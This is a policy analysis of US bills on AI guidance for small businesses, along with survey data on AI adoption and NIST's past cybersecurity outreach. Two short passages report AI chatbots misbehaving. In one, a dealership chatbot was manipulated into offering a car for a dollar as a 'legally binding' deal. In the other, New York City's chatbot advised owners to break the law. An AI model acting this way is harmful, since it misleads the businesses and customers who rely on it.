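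## How does it differ from the other bills on AI for small businesses?

Three other bills in this Congress would teach small businesses about AI. They differ from H.R. 3679 mainly in who does the work. H.R. 3679 would have NIST write or choose guidance. The AI for Main Street Act would have advisers at Small Business Development Centers teach owners in person, and the AI-WISE Act would have the SBA put lessons online. Cantwell and Moran's bill, S. 3888, would have the Commerce Department write training material, largely through NIST, and would let the department pay other organizations to deliver the training.

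There are several bills partly because the House Science Committee oversees NIST and the House Small Business Committee oversees the SBA, and each approved bills for its own agency. Two other bills are related: S. 305 covers loans for software, and H.R. 8881 covers the SBA's own use of AI.

| Bill | Who acts | What they produce | Deadline | Money | How Congress would learn the results | Status in December 2026 |
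|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3679 | NIST, with the SBA | Guidance, new or existing | None for the guidance | No sum; depends on appropriations | One report within four years, with feedback | Passed House; in Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI for Main Street Act (H.R. 5764) | Small Business Development Centers | Advice, training and outreach | None | No additional money | No requirement | Passed House; in Senate Small Business Committee |
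| AI-WISE Act (H.R. 5784) | SBA | Online lessons | 180 days | No additional money | No requirement | Passed House; no Senate vote |
| S. 3888 | Commerce Department, through NIST and its manufacturing centers | Training material and optional grants | One year | No sum | Yearly reports on users, revenues, sales and workforces | In Senate Commerce Committee |
| S. 305 | SBA and its lenders | Loans for software, including AI tools | None | Existing loan program | No requirement | Senate hearing held; House passed its counterpart, H.R. 915 |
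| H.R. 8881 | SBA | Reports on its own AI use | 90 days, then yearly | No sum | The reports themselves | Passed House; no Senate vote |

None of these bills appears to have become law, and any that Congress does not pass will lapse along with H.R. 3679 on 3 January.

### The AI for Main Street Act

The Small Business Act lists the services that every Small Business Development Center must offer. The version of the *AI for Main Street Act* that the House passed would add help with evaluating AI to that list. The centers would have to offer training on best practices, bringing AI into a firm's operations, and using it for purposes such as cybersecurity and regulatory compliance. They would also have to reach out to small business owners "to the extent practical".

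The centers can already do all this. In September 2024 they launched AI U, a program with Google that offers hands-on training, clinics and technical help. Roger Williams, the Texas Republican who chairs the Small Business Committee, told the House that the bill would build on AI U by making such help a core duty across the network, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The bill would matter most to owners whose local center does not yet cover AI.

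But it provides no money for the extra work. eWeek's *House Passes Historic AI Bill for US Small Businesses* (2026) noted that this raises doubts about capacity in a network of 62 centers with more than 900 locations. Advisers who spend time teaching AI have less time to help with loan applications. Another Google program gives a rough idea of the cost. In October 2025 the company announced $5 million to train 40,000 small businesses, or $125 each. At that rate, training a million businesses, about one in seven of the small firms that have employees, would cost $125 million.

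The House passed the bill by 395–14 on 20 January 2026, with 22 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *AI for Main Street Act* (2026). The 14 opponents do not appear to have explained their votes. All three members who spoke on the floor supported the bill, and the Small Business Committee had approved it 27–0. Some of the 14 may oppose new federal duties in general, or may have disliked a duty that came without funding, but nothing in the debate supports either guess. Williams, a supporter, asked for the recorded vote, so the request was not a sign of opposition.

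The vote on the AI for Main Street Act is probably the best available guide to how a recorded vote on H.R. 3679 would have gone. That bill is as voluntary for businesses as H.R. 3679 and nearly as cheap, and about 3 percent of the members who voted opposed it.

The Senate sent the bill to its Small Business Committee on 26 January, and Congress Docket's *AI for Main Street Act* (2026) listed no further action as of June. Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had introduced a Senate companion, S. 3586, on 7 January, according to Bill Sponsor's *S. 3586* (2026). Cantwell therefore supports both teaching through the centers and new material from the Commerce Department, and presumably does not see them as alternatives.

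### The AI-WISE Act

The House passed the AI-WISE Act (Artificial Intelligence Wisdom for Innovative Small Enterprises Act) by voice vote on the same day. Hillary Scholten, a Michigan Democrat, and Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, led the bill, which would give the SBA 180 days to put lessons about AI on a learning website it already runs.

The lessons must cover ten topics "to the extent practicable", including how AI models work and where they fail, how to keep user input private, how to keep people involved in important decisions, and how to tell whether a tool is worth adopting (Congressional Record, 2026). H.R. 3679 would have NIST help firms find "proper use cases" but would leave most of these topics to the agency's judgment.

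Nydia Velázquez of New York, the Small Business Committee's senior Democrat, gave the committee an example of why owners need to know a model's limits. A Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, used a chatbot for customer service, and someone manipulated it into offering a Tahoe for a dollar and calling the offer legally binding. A short lesson could warn dealers not to let a chatbot quote prices unless someone checks them.

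AI-WISE would require the SBA to consult NIST and a new working group while writing and maintaining the lessons. The group would include people from business, universities, trade associations and each of the SBA's resource partners. H.R. 3679 has no such requirement, so AI-WISE is better on this point. But AI-WISE exempts the group from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings, so the public might not learn what company representatives had recommended. OpenAI and Intuit, which both sell AI tools that small businesses use, sent letters supporting AI-WISE, according to the House Committee on Small Business (2026), though the bill bars the SBA from favoring any company's product.

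AI-WISE would also require the SBA to keep the lessons accurate and current, as far as practicable, while H.R. 3679 would let NIST wait two years between reviews. The AI-WISE rule is stricter in principle, but the bill requires no report to Congress, so members would have no regular way to find out whether the SBA was following it.

### What S. 3888 would require

Cantwell and Moran introduced S. 3888 on 12 February 2026, eleven days before the House passed H.R. 3679. The U.S. Senate's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of 2026* (2026), the draft linked in Cantwell's press release, would direct the secretary of commerce to develop training material within a year. The secretary would act through NIST's director and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, and would consult the SBA, the Agriculture Department and people from the private sector. SBA resource partners would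 then help distribute the material, much as they would under H.R. 3679.

The Senate Commerce Committee press release describes updates at least every two years and "biannual" reports, while this draft has yearly updates and reports. The release also describes a power to accept private gifts for the grants and a rule that at least 25 percent of grant funds go toward small businesses in rural or underserved areas. This draft has neither provision. It does require training material for rural, Tribal and underserved communities, but it reserves no money for them.

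Most of the release's description matches an older bill. The U.S. Senate's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training and Toolkit Act of 2024* (2024) included the power to accept gifts, as well as updates and a report every two years. Staff may have reused the earlier description without checking it against the new text. The 25 percent share is harder to explain, because it is not in the 2024 draft either.

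The bill as filed seems to match the 2026 draft, since Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3888*, a machine-written summary of the filed text, also lists a review within 18 months, yearly updates and a three-year limit. The bill was still in the Commerce Committee in June, according to Congress Docket's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of 2026* (2026), and no later action is apparent.

### S. 3888 and H.R. 3679 compared

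S. 3888 would be harder than H.R. 3679 to satisfy with little work. It would require the secretary of commerce to "develop" training within one year, while H.R. 3679 would let NIST "develop or identify" guidance and sets a deadline only for the first review. NIST could comply with H.R. 3679 by collecting existing guides sometime in the second year, after the deadline for training under S. 3888 would have passed.

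S. 3888 also requires the training to cover access to credit, accounting, business planning, cybersecurity, marketing, supply chains, government contracts and exporting. This would help the ten-person accounting firm from the earlier example, since the department could not leave out accounting. H.R. 3679 has only general criteria, which NIST could meet with a guide that doesn't cover accounting.

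However, a fixed list is more likely to become outdated than general criteria such as H.R. 3679's. S. 3888 requires lessons on "prompt engineering", or wording instructions to an AI model. The sponsors used the same phrase in their 2024 draft, when careful wording improved results more than it usually does with current models. S. 3888 also mentions "quantum hybrid tools", which combine quantum and ordinary computers and are useless to nearly all small firms, although the department could leave them out and teach only AI.

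H.R. 3679 has some safeguards that S. 3888 lacks. It requires case studies and neutrality between technologies, and it directs NIST to refer firms to its privacy and AI risk frameworks. S. 3888 covers cybersecurity but does not mention privacy. A Commerce Department course could meet all of S. 3888's requirements and still teach little about when a business should avoid AI.

The largest difference is in how Congress would judge the results. NIST's single report under H.R. 3679 would describe how people used the guidance and include relevant feedback. The yearly reports under S. 3888 would have to state the number and type of businesses using the training and its effect on their revenues, sales and workforces. These are much better measures, but the training's effect is hard to determine. Suppose firms that took the training grew by 8 percent in a year and other firms by 5 percent. The training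 might have caused the difference, or ambitious owners might have been more likely to sign up. S. 3888 does not require a comparison group or provide money for collecting the figures.

The timetable makes this harder. If the president signed S. 3888 on 31 December 2026, the latest dates would be:

- 31 December 2027 for the training material and an initial report.
- 30 June 2028 for the first review.
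- 31 December 2028 for the first report on outcomes.
- 30 June 2029 for the second review.
- 31 December 2029 for the second report on outcomes, on the day the law expires.

The initial report could be due before anyone had used the training. The first report on outcomes would cover about a year of use at most, and the department could argue that it no longer had to write the second. Congress might therefore have to decide whether to renew the program based on one early report.

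The sponsors' substitute text from the previous Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of 2024* (2024), is nearly identical but proposed a seven-year trial, long enough for at least five reports on outcomes. A three-year limit may make the bill easier to pass, and it would force Congress to look at the program again. But revenues respond slowly to training, so three years is probably too short to show much of the program's effect on them.

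H.R. 3679 has no end date, so NIST's reviews would continue until Congress changed the law, whether or not the guidance had helped.

### Loans for software, and the SBA's own AI

S. 305, from Young, is the only one of these bills that deals with how a business pays for AI. It would state that firms can use loans from the SBA's main loan program, 7(a), to buy business software, cloud services and AI tools. QuorumCivic's *Congress expands small-business loans to cover software and AI tools*, a bill-tracking page, lists a hearing as the latest Senate action. The House passed its own version, H.R. 915, by 414–4 on 24 June 2026, according to Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 586* (2026).

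H.R. 915 would probably have little practical effect. Mark Alford, the Missouri Republican who sponsored both H.R. 915 and the AI for Main Street Act, argued that uncertainty about the rules had slowed lending. But Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat who also supported the bill, said that businesses could already use 7(a) loans to finance digital tools, according to the Congressional Record (2026). He put the average 7(a) loan in 2026 at about $533,000. A loan of that size might suit a manufacturer buying an inspection system, but a firm that wants a few chatbot subscriptions can pay for them monthly.

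H.R. 8881 concerns the SBA itself. Federal law requires agencies to publish lists of the ways they use AI. The SBA published none from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. FedScoop's *House passes bill to force SBA's hand on AI reporting* noted that the first list came out in March 2026, two months late. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), states that officials could not explain these lapses and cited staff turnover and a lack of records.

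H.R. 8881 would require the SBA to report to Congress every year on how it uses AI, the benefits and risks, and how it keeps people involved in important decisions. The House passed it by voice vote on 23 June, seven weeks after GAO's report. H.R. 8664 would order the SBA to carry out GAO's recommendation to set up proper reporting procedures.

In the debate on H.R. 8881, Olszewski gave an example of what can go wrong when a government uses AI to advise businesses. New York City launched a chatbot for small firms in 2023, and reporters found that its answers encouraged owners to break the law, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The mayor later shut it down.

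GAO also found that the SBA had paused all its AI use in March 2025 to review its policies. The pause was still in force in April 2026, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. The pause matters only a little for H.R. 3679, because the SBA can pass on a NIST guide without using AI itself. It is a more serious concern for AI-WISE, which would give the SBA six months to write its own lessons on choosing and managing AI tools. The agency has little recent practice at either.

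### Would the bills duplicate one another?

Members seem to have said almost nothing about how the NIST and SBA bills would fit together, though they knew duplication could be an objection. At the November 2025 session where the Small Business Committee approved both SBA bills, Velázquez opposed a different bill, which would have made an SBA complaints hotline permanent, arguing in part that a similar hotline already existed and a second would drain the agency's resources. Velázquez did not make this argument against either AI bill and voted for both.

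Williams told the committee that AI-WISE would bring together the SBA, NIST and AI leaders and use the resources they already had. The bill's text partly supports this, since it would require the SBA to consult NIST, as far as practicable, and to consider material that its resource partners had already developed. But the AI for Main Street Act does not mention NIST, and none of the bills would require the development centers to teach from NIST's guidance.

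H.R. 3679 overlaps most with S. 3888, because NIST would do much of the work under both. If Congress passed both, NIST could use one set of material for the two bills. It could help write the training that S. 3888 requires, add case studies, and then "identify" the result as its guidance under H.R. 3679. The bills would also partly offset each other's weaknesses, since S. 3888 would require the material within a year and H.R. 3679 would keep NIST reviewing it after S. 3888 expired.

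H.R. 3679 and the two SBA bills could also complement each other. For the accounting firm, NIST could work out how to test a tool that reads receipts, and the SBA could turn this into a ten-minute online lesson. An adviser at a development center could then help the partners run the test on their own receipts.

If all three bills became law on 31 December 2026, the SBA's lessons would be due by 29 June 2027, while NIST would have no fixed date for its guidance. The SBA would therefore probably have to write its lessons before NIST's guidance was ready. If NIST then adopted those lessons as part of its own collection, which H.R. 3679 allows, small businesses would gain little from NIST's expertise.

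Conflicting advice would be a worse problem than wasted money, since a few guides are cheap to write. The SBA might teach the accounting firm that a paid chatbot is safe for client records, while NIST advises it in a guide to remove the names first. The partners would have no good way to choose and might reasonably stop reading both. The agencies could avoid this without a new law by agreeing on one text for the basics.

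H.R. 3679, AI-WISE and S. 3888 would each produce new guidance or collect what exists, but they would do far less to increase the number of people who can explain it. The same advisers would be expected to know all of the material. Only S. 3888 would allow grants for teaching, but it doesn't require the secretary to award them and authorizes no money for them.

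## Do small businesses lag behind in using AI, and why?

Small businesses use AI less than large ones. In the second half of 2026, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with roughly a fifth of the smallest employers. But most owners with no plans to use AI say it does not apply to their business, and far fewer name a problem that a NIST guide could solve.

### How the Census Bureau measures AI use

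The best source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million employers, splits it into six groups and contacts one group of about 200,000 every two weeks (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Answering is voluntary. The Bureau asked extra questions about AI from November 2025 to February 2026, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses replied, roughly 10 percent of the sample. The Bureau adjusts the results for differences in response by state, industry and size, but not by interest in AI, so its estimate of AI use would be too high if businesses interested in AI were more likely to reply.

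The survey leaves out businesses with no employees, which make up about four in five of the firms the bill would cover, so the Census rates don't measure AI use by freelancers and sole traders.

In November 2025, the Bureau stopped asking whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether it had used AI "in any of its business functions". A garage owner who had a chatbot write an advertisement would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Measured use jumped from about 10 to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

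A government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, so some of the jump could be real growth, but it can't be much. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculated for the Federal Reserve that use had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September. Six more weeks at that pace would add about half a point.

| Date | Question | Businesses using AI |
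|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| Latest figure, December 2026 | Any business function | 25.0% |

The first three figures come from the think tank EIG and the fourth from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The latest figure is from a Goldman Sachs note that Lichtenberg summarized for Fortune in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Lichtenberg adds that "another 28.2%" expect to use AI within six months, but this is almost certainly the total, including current users, because the Bureau asks every business about future use. Current use is 2.3 points above what businesses predicted six months ago, so that prediction was 22.7 percent, which fits the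 20 to 23 percent that the Bureau reported for expected use in the spring.

### Is the gap widening?

AI use rises with firm size. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averaged the six most recent surveys as of 22 October 2026. The rate was 40.7 percent at firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5 percent at those with 100 to 249, 27.9 percent at those with 50 to 99 and 23.8 percent at those with 20 to 49. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* put the rate for the smallest firms at roughly a fifth in August.

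The House Science Committee writes in its one-page summary of the bill that the gap between small and larger businesses "continues to widen". It gives no figures and may mean a gap in competitiveness rather than AI use. If it means AI use, it is right about the period since 2023 as a whole. In late 2023, according to Willison's chart, 3 to 5 percent of firms in every size group used AI, so the gap was at most two points. By September 2025 the range was 7 to 13 percent, a gap of about six points. The ratio between the groups changed much less, because use roughly doubled in all of them. Under the new question, the largest firms are still about twice as likely to use AI as the smallest.

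The SBA Office of Advocacy reached the opposite conclusion, that small businesses were catching up. Its *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025) reported that AI use among firms with fewer than 250 employees had risen from 6.3 to 8.8 percent in six months. Large firms had started the period at 11.1 percent, and the office judged that small firms were about a year behind. The NWI Times noted that the gap narrowed partly because use fell among large firms.

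That fall is weak evidence. Each two-week survey drew about 20,000 replies in late 2025, but Allen's figures imply that only about 440 came from firms with 250 or more employees. In a sample that small, a rate of 11 percent has a margin of error of around three points, so a small drop could easily be chance. Willison's average, which smooths out such swings, was about 13 percent for the largest firms in the month Advocacy published its claim.

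The gap widened again between December 2025 and May 2026. The Census Bureau found that AI use increased over that period at firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly at smaller ones.

The trend since May is less clear. The national rate has risen by about five percentage points. Firms with 50 or more employees are only 5 percent of employers, so even a ten-point rise in use among them would have raised the national rate by only half a point. Small firms must therefore account for most of the increase, although the Bureau also switched to a new sample in late July, which may have changed the figure somewhat. But Lichtenberg reports that growth has slowed at businesses with fewer than ten employees, while more than half of those with over 250 expect to be using AI within six months. If they do, the gap will probably keep growing.

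Last winter, the smallest firms used AI slightly more than firms in the next size group, and use then climbed with size, a pattern Bonney and colleagues describe as J-shaped. This may be because young firms, which tend to be small, are keen users of AI. By August, Poleg's chart showed use rising steadily with size, so the smallest firms seem to have lost their lead.

Some of the gap also comes from counting firms rather than workers. A large firm has more employees and departments, and AI use by any one of them may lead the firm to report using AI. If every worker in the country had the same 5 percent chance of bringing AI into the business, the chance that at least one had done so would be 19 percent at a firm of four and 64 percent at a firm of 20. Real firms are more complicated, since workers copy one another and managers make decisions for everyone. But a rate twice as high at large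 firms does not mean that their employees use AI twice as much.

### Why other surveys give much higher figures

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported that 58 percent of small businesses used generative AI in 2025. The Census Bureau's estimate of AI use among businesses of all sizes stayed below 20 percent that year. Other estimates fall between these figures or exceed 58 percent.

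| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Who runs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | Random sample of employers, about 10% of whom reply | The business used AI in any function in the last two weeks | Census Bureau | 18% in late 2025, 25% now |
| Small Business Credit Survey | Volunteers with 1–499 employees, mostly from contact lists | The firm or any employee uses AI for work | Federal Reserve Banks | 46% in fall 2025 |
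| Chamber of Commerce survey | Small businesses | Use of generative AI | Chamber of Commerce | 58% in 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI | Atlanta Fed | 78% in November 2025 |
| Ramp payment data | Customers of Ramp, a payments company | The business paid for an AI product | Ramp | Over half in September 2026 |

The measured share of firms using AI depends heavily on how a survey defines use. Suppose that eight of 100 firms use AI in what they sell, as a translation agency might. Nine more use it only for marketing or bookkeeping. Another six have not adopted AI as businesses, but an employee at each writes letters with a chatbot. A further 20 use AI only through features of software they already had, such as a program that sorts receipts. A survey would count 8 percent of these firms as using AI under the old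 Census question, 17 percent under the new one, 23 percent if it also included employees' own use, and 43 percent if it included the software features as well.

Estimates of AI use are higher when the definition is broader. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function last winter. According to its abstract, workers used AI for some task at 23 percent of firms. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* found 46 percent, using a definition that includes "features of software you already use".

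Of the firms in that 46 percent, about half said they were only experimenting with AI, 44 percent had partly integrated it into their work and 7 percent had fully integrated it. If only the last two groups count as users, the rate falls to about 23 percent, which is fairly close to the Census figure.

Weighting matters almost as much. The share of employees who work at firms that use AI is much higher than the share of firms that use it, because a few large employers have most of the workers. The next table applies recent Census rates to Allen's breakdown of firms and jobs. The 20 percent rate for the smallest group is a round figure for illustration.

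| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 20% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Multiplying the last column by each group's share of firms and adding the results gives a national rate of 21 percent. Using shares of employees instead gives 34 percent. Bonney and colleagues found nearly the same difference in Census Bureau records, with 18 percent of firms using AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. This difference in weighting explains part of the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent figure. That figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of people who work somewhere that uses AI, but a very poor guide to the share of small businesses that use it.

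The Chamber's 58 percent probably reflects a looser idea of "use" and respondents who are more comfortable with technology than most owners. *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary of its latest survey, reports that nearly all the small businesses use at least one technology platform and 41 percent use more than six. Weighting does not explain the 58 percent, since the survey behind that figure covers only small businesses. The mix of industries does not explain it either. The Chamber's witness told Congress that about half of retailers, restaurants and other brick-and-mortar businesses use generative AI, according to the small-business news site ASBN, while the Census Bureau put retail at around 14 percent in May.

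The Chamber also has a stake in the answer. Its members went to Congress in October 2026 to ask for one national set of AI rules instead of 50, and to argue that AI must stay accessible to small firms. A high rate of use helps that argument, which is a reason to check the figure against others but not to assume it is wrong.

Counting every "don't know" answer as a yes would not close the gap either. In North Carolina, 18.9 percent of businesses answered yes to the Census question on AI use and 10.4 percent did not know, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The combined rate would be only about 29 percent.

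Payment records don't depend on what owners mean by "use", but they miss owners who use only free chatbots. The Ramp figure, published in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), also covers only Ramp's customers, who are probably more open to new software than the average small business. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) covers a much broader group by tracking payments to AI services from the bank's own business accounts.

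For the purposes of H.R. 3679, the Census rate is the best measure of how many employers have deliberately adopted AI. The Federal Reserve Banks' figure is a better guide to how many might need advice on using it safely, because an employee using a free chatbot can leak client data even if the owner doesn't think the business uses AI.

### The reasons firms give

The Census Bureau and the Federal Reserve Banks both asked businesses with no plans to use AI why they had none, and firms could choose more than one reason. The Census figures below are for North Carolina, where businesses are close to the national average on every main measure of AI use.

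| Reason | Federal Reserve Banks | North Carolina Department of Commerce | Could guidance help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not apply to the business | 56% | 63% | Only if the owner is mistaken |
| Prefer not to use it | 30% | – | Rarely |
| Lack of knowledge | – | 22% | Yes |
| Too difficult or confusing | 13% | – | Yes |
| Finding the right tool | 19% | – | Partly |
| Privacy or security | 18% | 22% | Partly |
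| Accuracy | 17% | – | Partly |
| Technology not mature enough | – | 13% | Rarely |
| Ethical or social concerns | 16% | – | Rarely |
| Cost | 13% | 7% | Hardly |
| Lack of time | 12% | – | A little, if the guide is short |
| Lack of skilled staff | – | 6% | A little |

The clearest argument for the bill is that some firms do not plan to use AI because they lack knowledge about it. About 56 percent of US employers do not plan to use AI. If 22 percent of those lack knowledge, as in North Carolina, that would be nearly 900,000 firms. By the same calculation, about 2.5 million would say that AI does not apply to them.

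NIST could explain which client records should never go into a chatbot and show owners how to test a tool's accuracy, but it could not change a vendor's privacy terms or make the tool more accurate. An owner who tests a tool carefully may well conclude that it is not good enough. In that case, the guidance would have succeeded without raising the adoption rate.

Cost ranks low on both lists, although the bill's supporters often mention money. One explanation is that owners who see no use for AI have never looked at the price. Among firms that plan to start using AI within a year, 32 percent named cost as a challenge. A guide might at least keep some of these firms from buying the wrong product.

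Legal uncertainty appears on neither published list. But in the Chamber's survey, as ASBN reported, about a third of small businesses that had not adopted generative AI pointed to unclear regulation. Another third were unsure how AI applied to their business, and about a fifth could not find trained workers. The Chamber campaigns for a single national law, so it had good reason to ask about regulation. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) provides some independent support. It analyzed small firms' answers to an open-ended question in 2024 and also found policy and regulatory limits among the barriers. More than 8,500 firms answered that question. NIST could summarize existing rules, such as the ban on tax preparers disclosing returns, but only lawmakers and courts can settle the unclear ones.

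The lists also omit the 22 percent of US employers who told the Census Bureau they did not know whether they would be using AI in six months. The Bureau asked only firms with no plans to use AI why they had none, so the survey does not show what holds the undecided back. They are probably easier to persuade than owners who have already said no.

### Would AI pay for the firms that do not use it?

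The bill's supporters treat low use of AI as a problem to fix. The opposing view is that many owners have correctly judged that AI would not be worth the trouble. For example, a chatbot can help a roofing company with its paperwork, but not with the roofing it is paid to do.

Differences between industries fit this view. In May, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail. Use is lower in industries where most of the work is physical, such as construction and transportation. Ignorance could be the main obstacle only if it were concentrated in the industries where AI is least useful.

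AI can also be a poor investment for a small firm because learning to use a tool takes about as long there as in a large one. Suppose it takes 20 hours to choose, test and learn a program that saves five minutes on each price quote. A firm that writes 200 quotes a month saves 200 hours a year and recovers the time in about five weeks. A firm that writes ten a month saves ten hours a year and needs two years, by which point the program may be obsolete, so its owner could reasonably decline. Guidance could help such firms. If a clear guide cut the 20 hours to eight, the small firm would recover its time in under ten months.

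The evidence on whether AI has helped businesses so far is mixed. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In an experiment described by Imas in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, AI advice helped entrepreneurs who were strong performers and hurt weak ones, so it made no difference on average.

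Small firms that use AI are much more positive. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 71 percent of those that gave an answer said AI had increased productivity, and 31 percent reported higher sales. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because an owner who saves an hour a week on emails can truthfully report a gain, while an executive asked about the whole company would not notice one that small. The small firms had also chosen to use AI, presumably because they expected it to help, so their answers don't show what would happen at firms that decided against it.

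Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* reports that AI had a positive impact on 93 percent of the businesses, but selection is an even bigger problem here because all 1,256 respondents had taken part in Goldman's own training program for small firms. The Chamber found that AI users are at least seven points more likely to report growth in sales, profits and staff. That finding has a similar weakness, since growing firms have more money and more reason to try new tools. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly also perform better, but this is also a correlation.

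A more general argument for concern is that small and medium-sized US firms are only 47 percent as productive as large ones, compared with an average of 60 percent in other advanced economies. These figures come from *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity* (2025) by ITIF, a think tank that favors wider use of technology. They show room for improvement, but not that AI would bring it about. If large firms gain more from AI than small ones, the productivity gap between them could grow even if every small firm adopted it.

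The best reason to doubt owners who see no use for AI is that businesses have underestimated their own future use. The current rate of 25.0 percent is 2.3 percentage points above what they forecast six months earlier, so some firms that expected to do without AI evidently found a use for it. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more productive plants were no more likely to use AI than others, while plants with structured management and modern computing systems were. This suggests that some firms fail to adopt AI because they are not organized for it, however useful it might be. But the data are from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the plants also named cost and the lack of a suitable use as their main barriers, though industrial AI costs far more to install than a chatbot.

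Both views are probably right about different firms. Owners in retail or construction who write little and handle few documents may lose almost nothing by waiting. An accounting or insurance office that has never tried AI is more likely to be missing out, because similar offices already use it for the same work. NIST would do better to focus on firms like these than to try to raise the national adoption rate, which also includes businesses with good reason not to use AI.

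Firms that already use AI, or soon will, may need the guidance more than other firms do. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 46 percent of users had trouble with accuracy and 43 percent with finding tools or adapting them to their needs. Of firms about to start using AI, 54 percent named finding or adapting tools as a challenge and 37 percent named the time needed for setup or training. According to a fact sheet from the North Carolina Department of Commerce, only 16 percent of the state's businesses that use AI had trained their current employees for it, and 63 percent had made no changes to how they operate.

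## What has NIST done for small businesses before, and what could it do now?

NIST has done a very similar job before. In 2018 Congress told it to give small businesses free advice on cybersecurity, and it had a website running within seven months, without new money. It is much less clear whether the advice made small firms safer. NIST also has plenty of AI material to start from, though it wrote nearly all of it for specialists.

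### The 2018 law

The *NIST Small Business Cybersecurity Act* (2018) gave NIST one year to "disseminate clear and concise resources" on managing cybersecurity risks. Supporters of H.R. 3679 name the website from that effort, the Small Business Cybersecurity Corner, as their model. The bill repeats much of the 2018 law's wording. Both call for technology-neutral guidance with case studies, and both cite the Stevenson-Wydler Act, a 1980 law on technology transfer. The bill probably took that citation from the 2018 law.

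| | 2018 law | H.R. 3679 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first guidance | One year | None |
| Style | "Clear and concise" | No requirement |
| Fit to the business | Must vary with the firm's size and type and the sensitivity of its data | Must suit a wide range of firms, with case studies of different sizes and types |
| Distribution | Websites of NIST and of other agencies that choose to take part | SBA resource partners |
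| Review | No fixed schedule | At least every two years |
| Report to Congress | None | One, within four years |
| Money | NIST's existing funds | Depends on appropriations |

H.R. 3679 is better on distribution than the 2018 law, which relied mostly on owners finding a website. It is also better on review and reporting. But it leaves out some useful parts of the older law, including the rule on sensitive data. That rule would have made NIST treat a florist who asks a chatbot for slogans differently from a clinic that uploads patients' notes, which needs much more advice.

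The 2018 law also told NIST to consider small businesses in its wider work on voluntary cybersecurity standards. H.R. 3679 has no such requirement for AI, so NIST could write a guide for small businesses and still not consider them when it next revises the AI Risk Management Framework.

### What NIST produced

The Corner was online by 5 March 2019, more than five months before the deadline, according to WaterISAC's *NIST Launches Small Business Cybersecurity Corner* (2019), a notice from a security group for water utilities. NIST director Walt Copan announced it at RSA, a large security conference. At first the Corner offered overviews of common threats, help with writing a security plan, advice on responding to an attack, and links to courses and videos.

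NIST was able to move quickly because it mostly collected existing material. According to NIST's *About Us* (2020), the site draws on federal agencies, nonprofits and several companies. To be considered, a resource must be public, free for others to use, accurate, and comprehensive on its subject. NIST does not give hands-on help to individual firms through the site, but it lists organizations that do.

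The collection has since grown to more than 70 resources, according to an undated NIST bulletin, including tip sheets, short videos and case studies, sorted by topic and industry. In March 2023 NIST also started a "community of interest", a group for small businesses and their advisers that now holds quarterly calls.

NIST has been much slower when it writes for small firms itself. Its guide for firms with no employees goes back to a 2009 publication (NIST, *Stronger Cybersecurity, Stronger Business*, 2026). NIST (2025) released a new draft "in non-technical language" on 1 May 2025 and took comments for two months. Another draft, *Small Business Cybersecurity* (Eliot, Marron and Thorn, 2026), followed on 14 April 2026, with comments open until 14 May. So a year after the 2025 draft, NIST was still collecting comments on a guide for freelancers with simple IT. If an AI guide took that long,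 many of its details would be out of date when it was published.

### Does anyone use it?

The Office of Rep. Haley Stevens calls the Corner "widely used" and credits it with improving small firms' security across the country, but gives no figures. NIST does publish one figure, the membership of its community of interest. Daniel Eliot, who leads NIST's work with small businesses, reports in *NIST Small Business Cybersecurity Quarterly Community of Interest Call* (2026) that more than 21,000 people had joined by June 2026.

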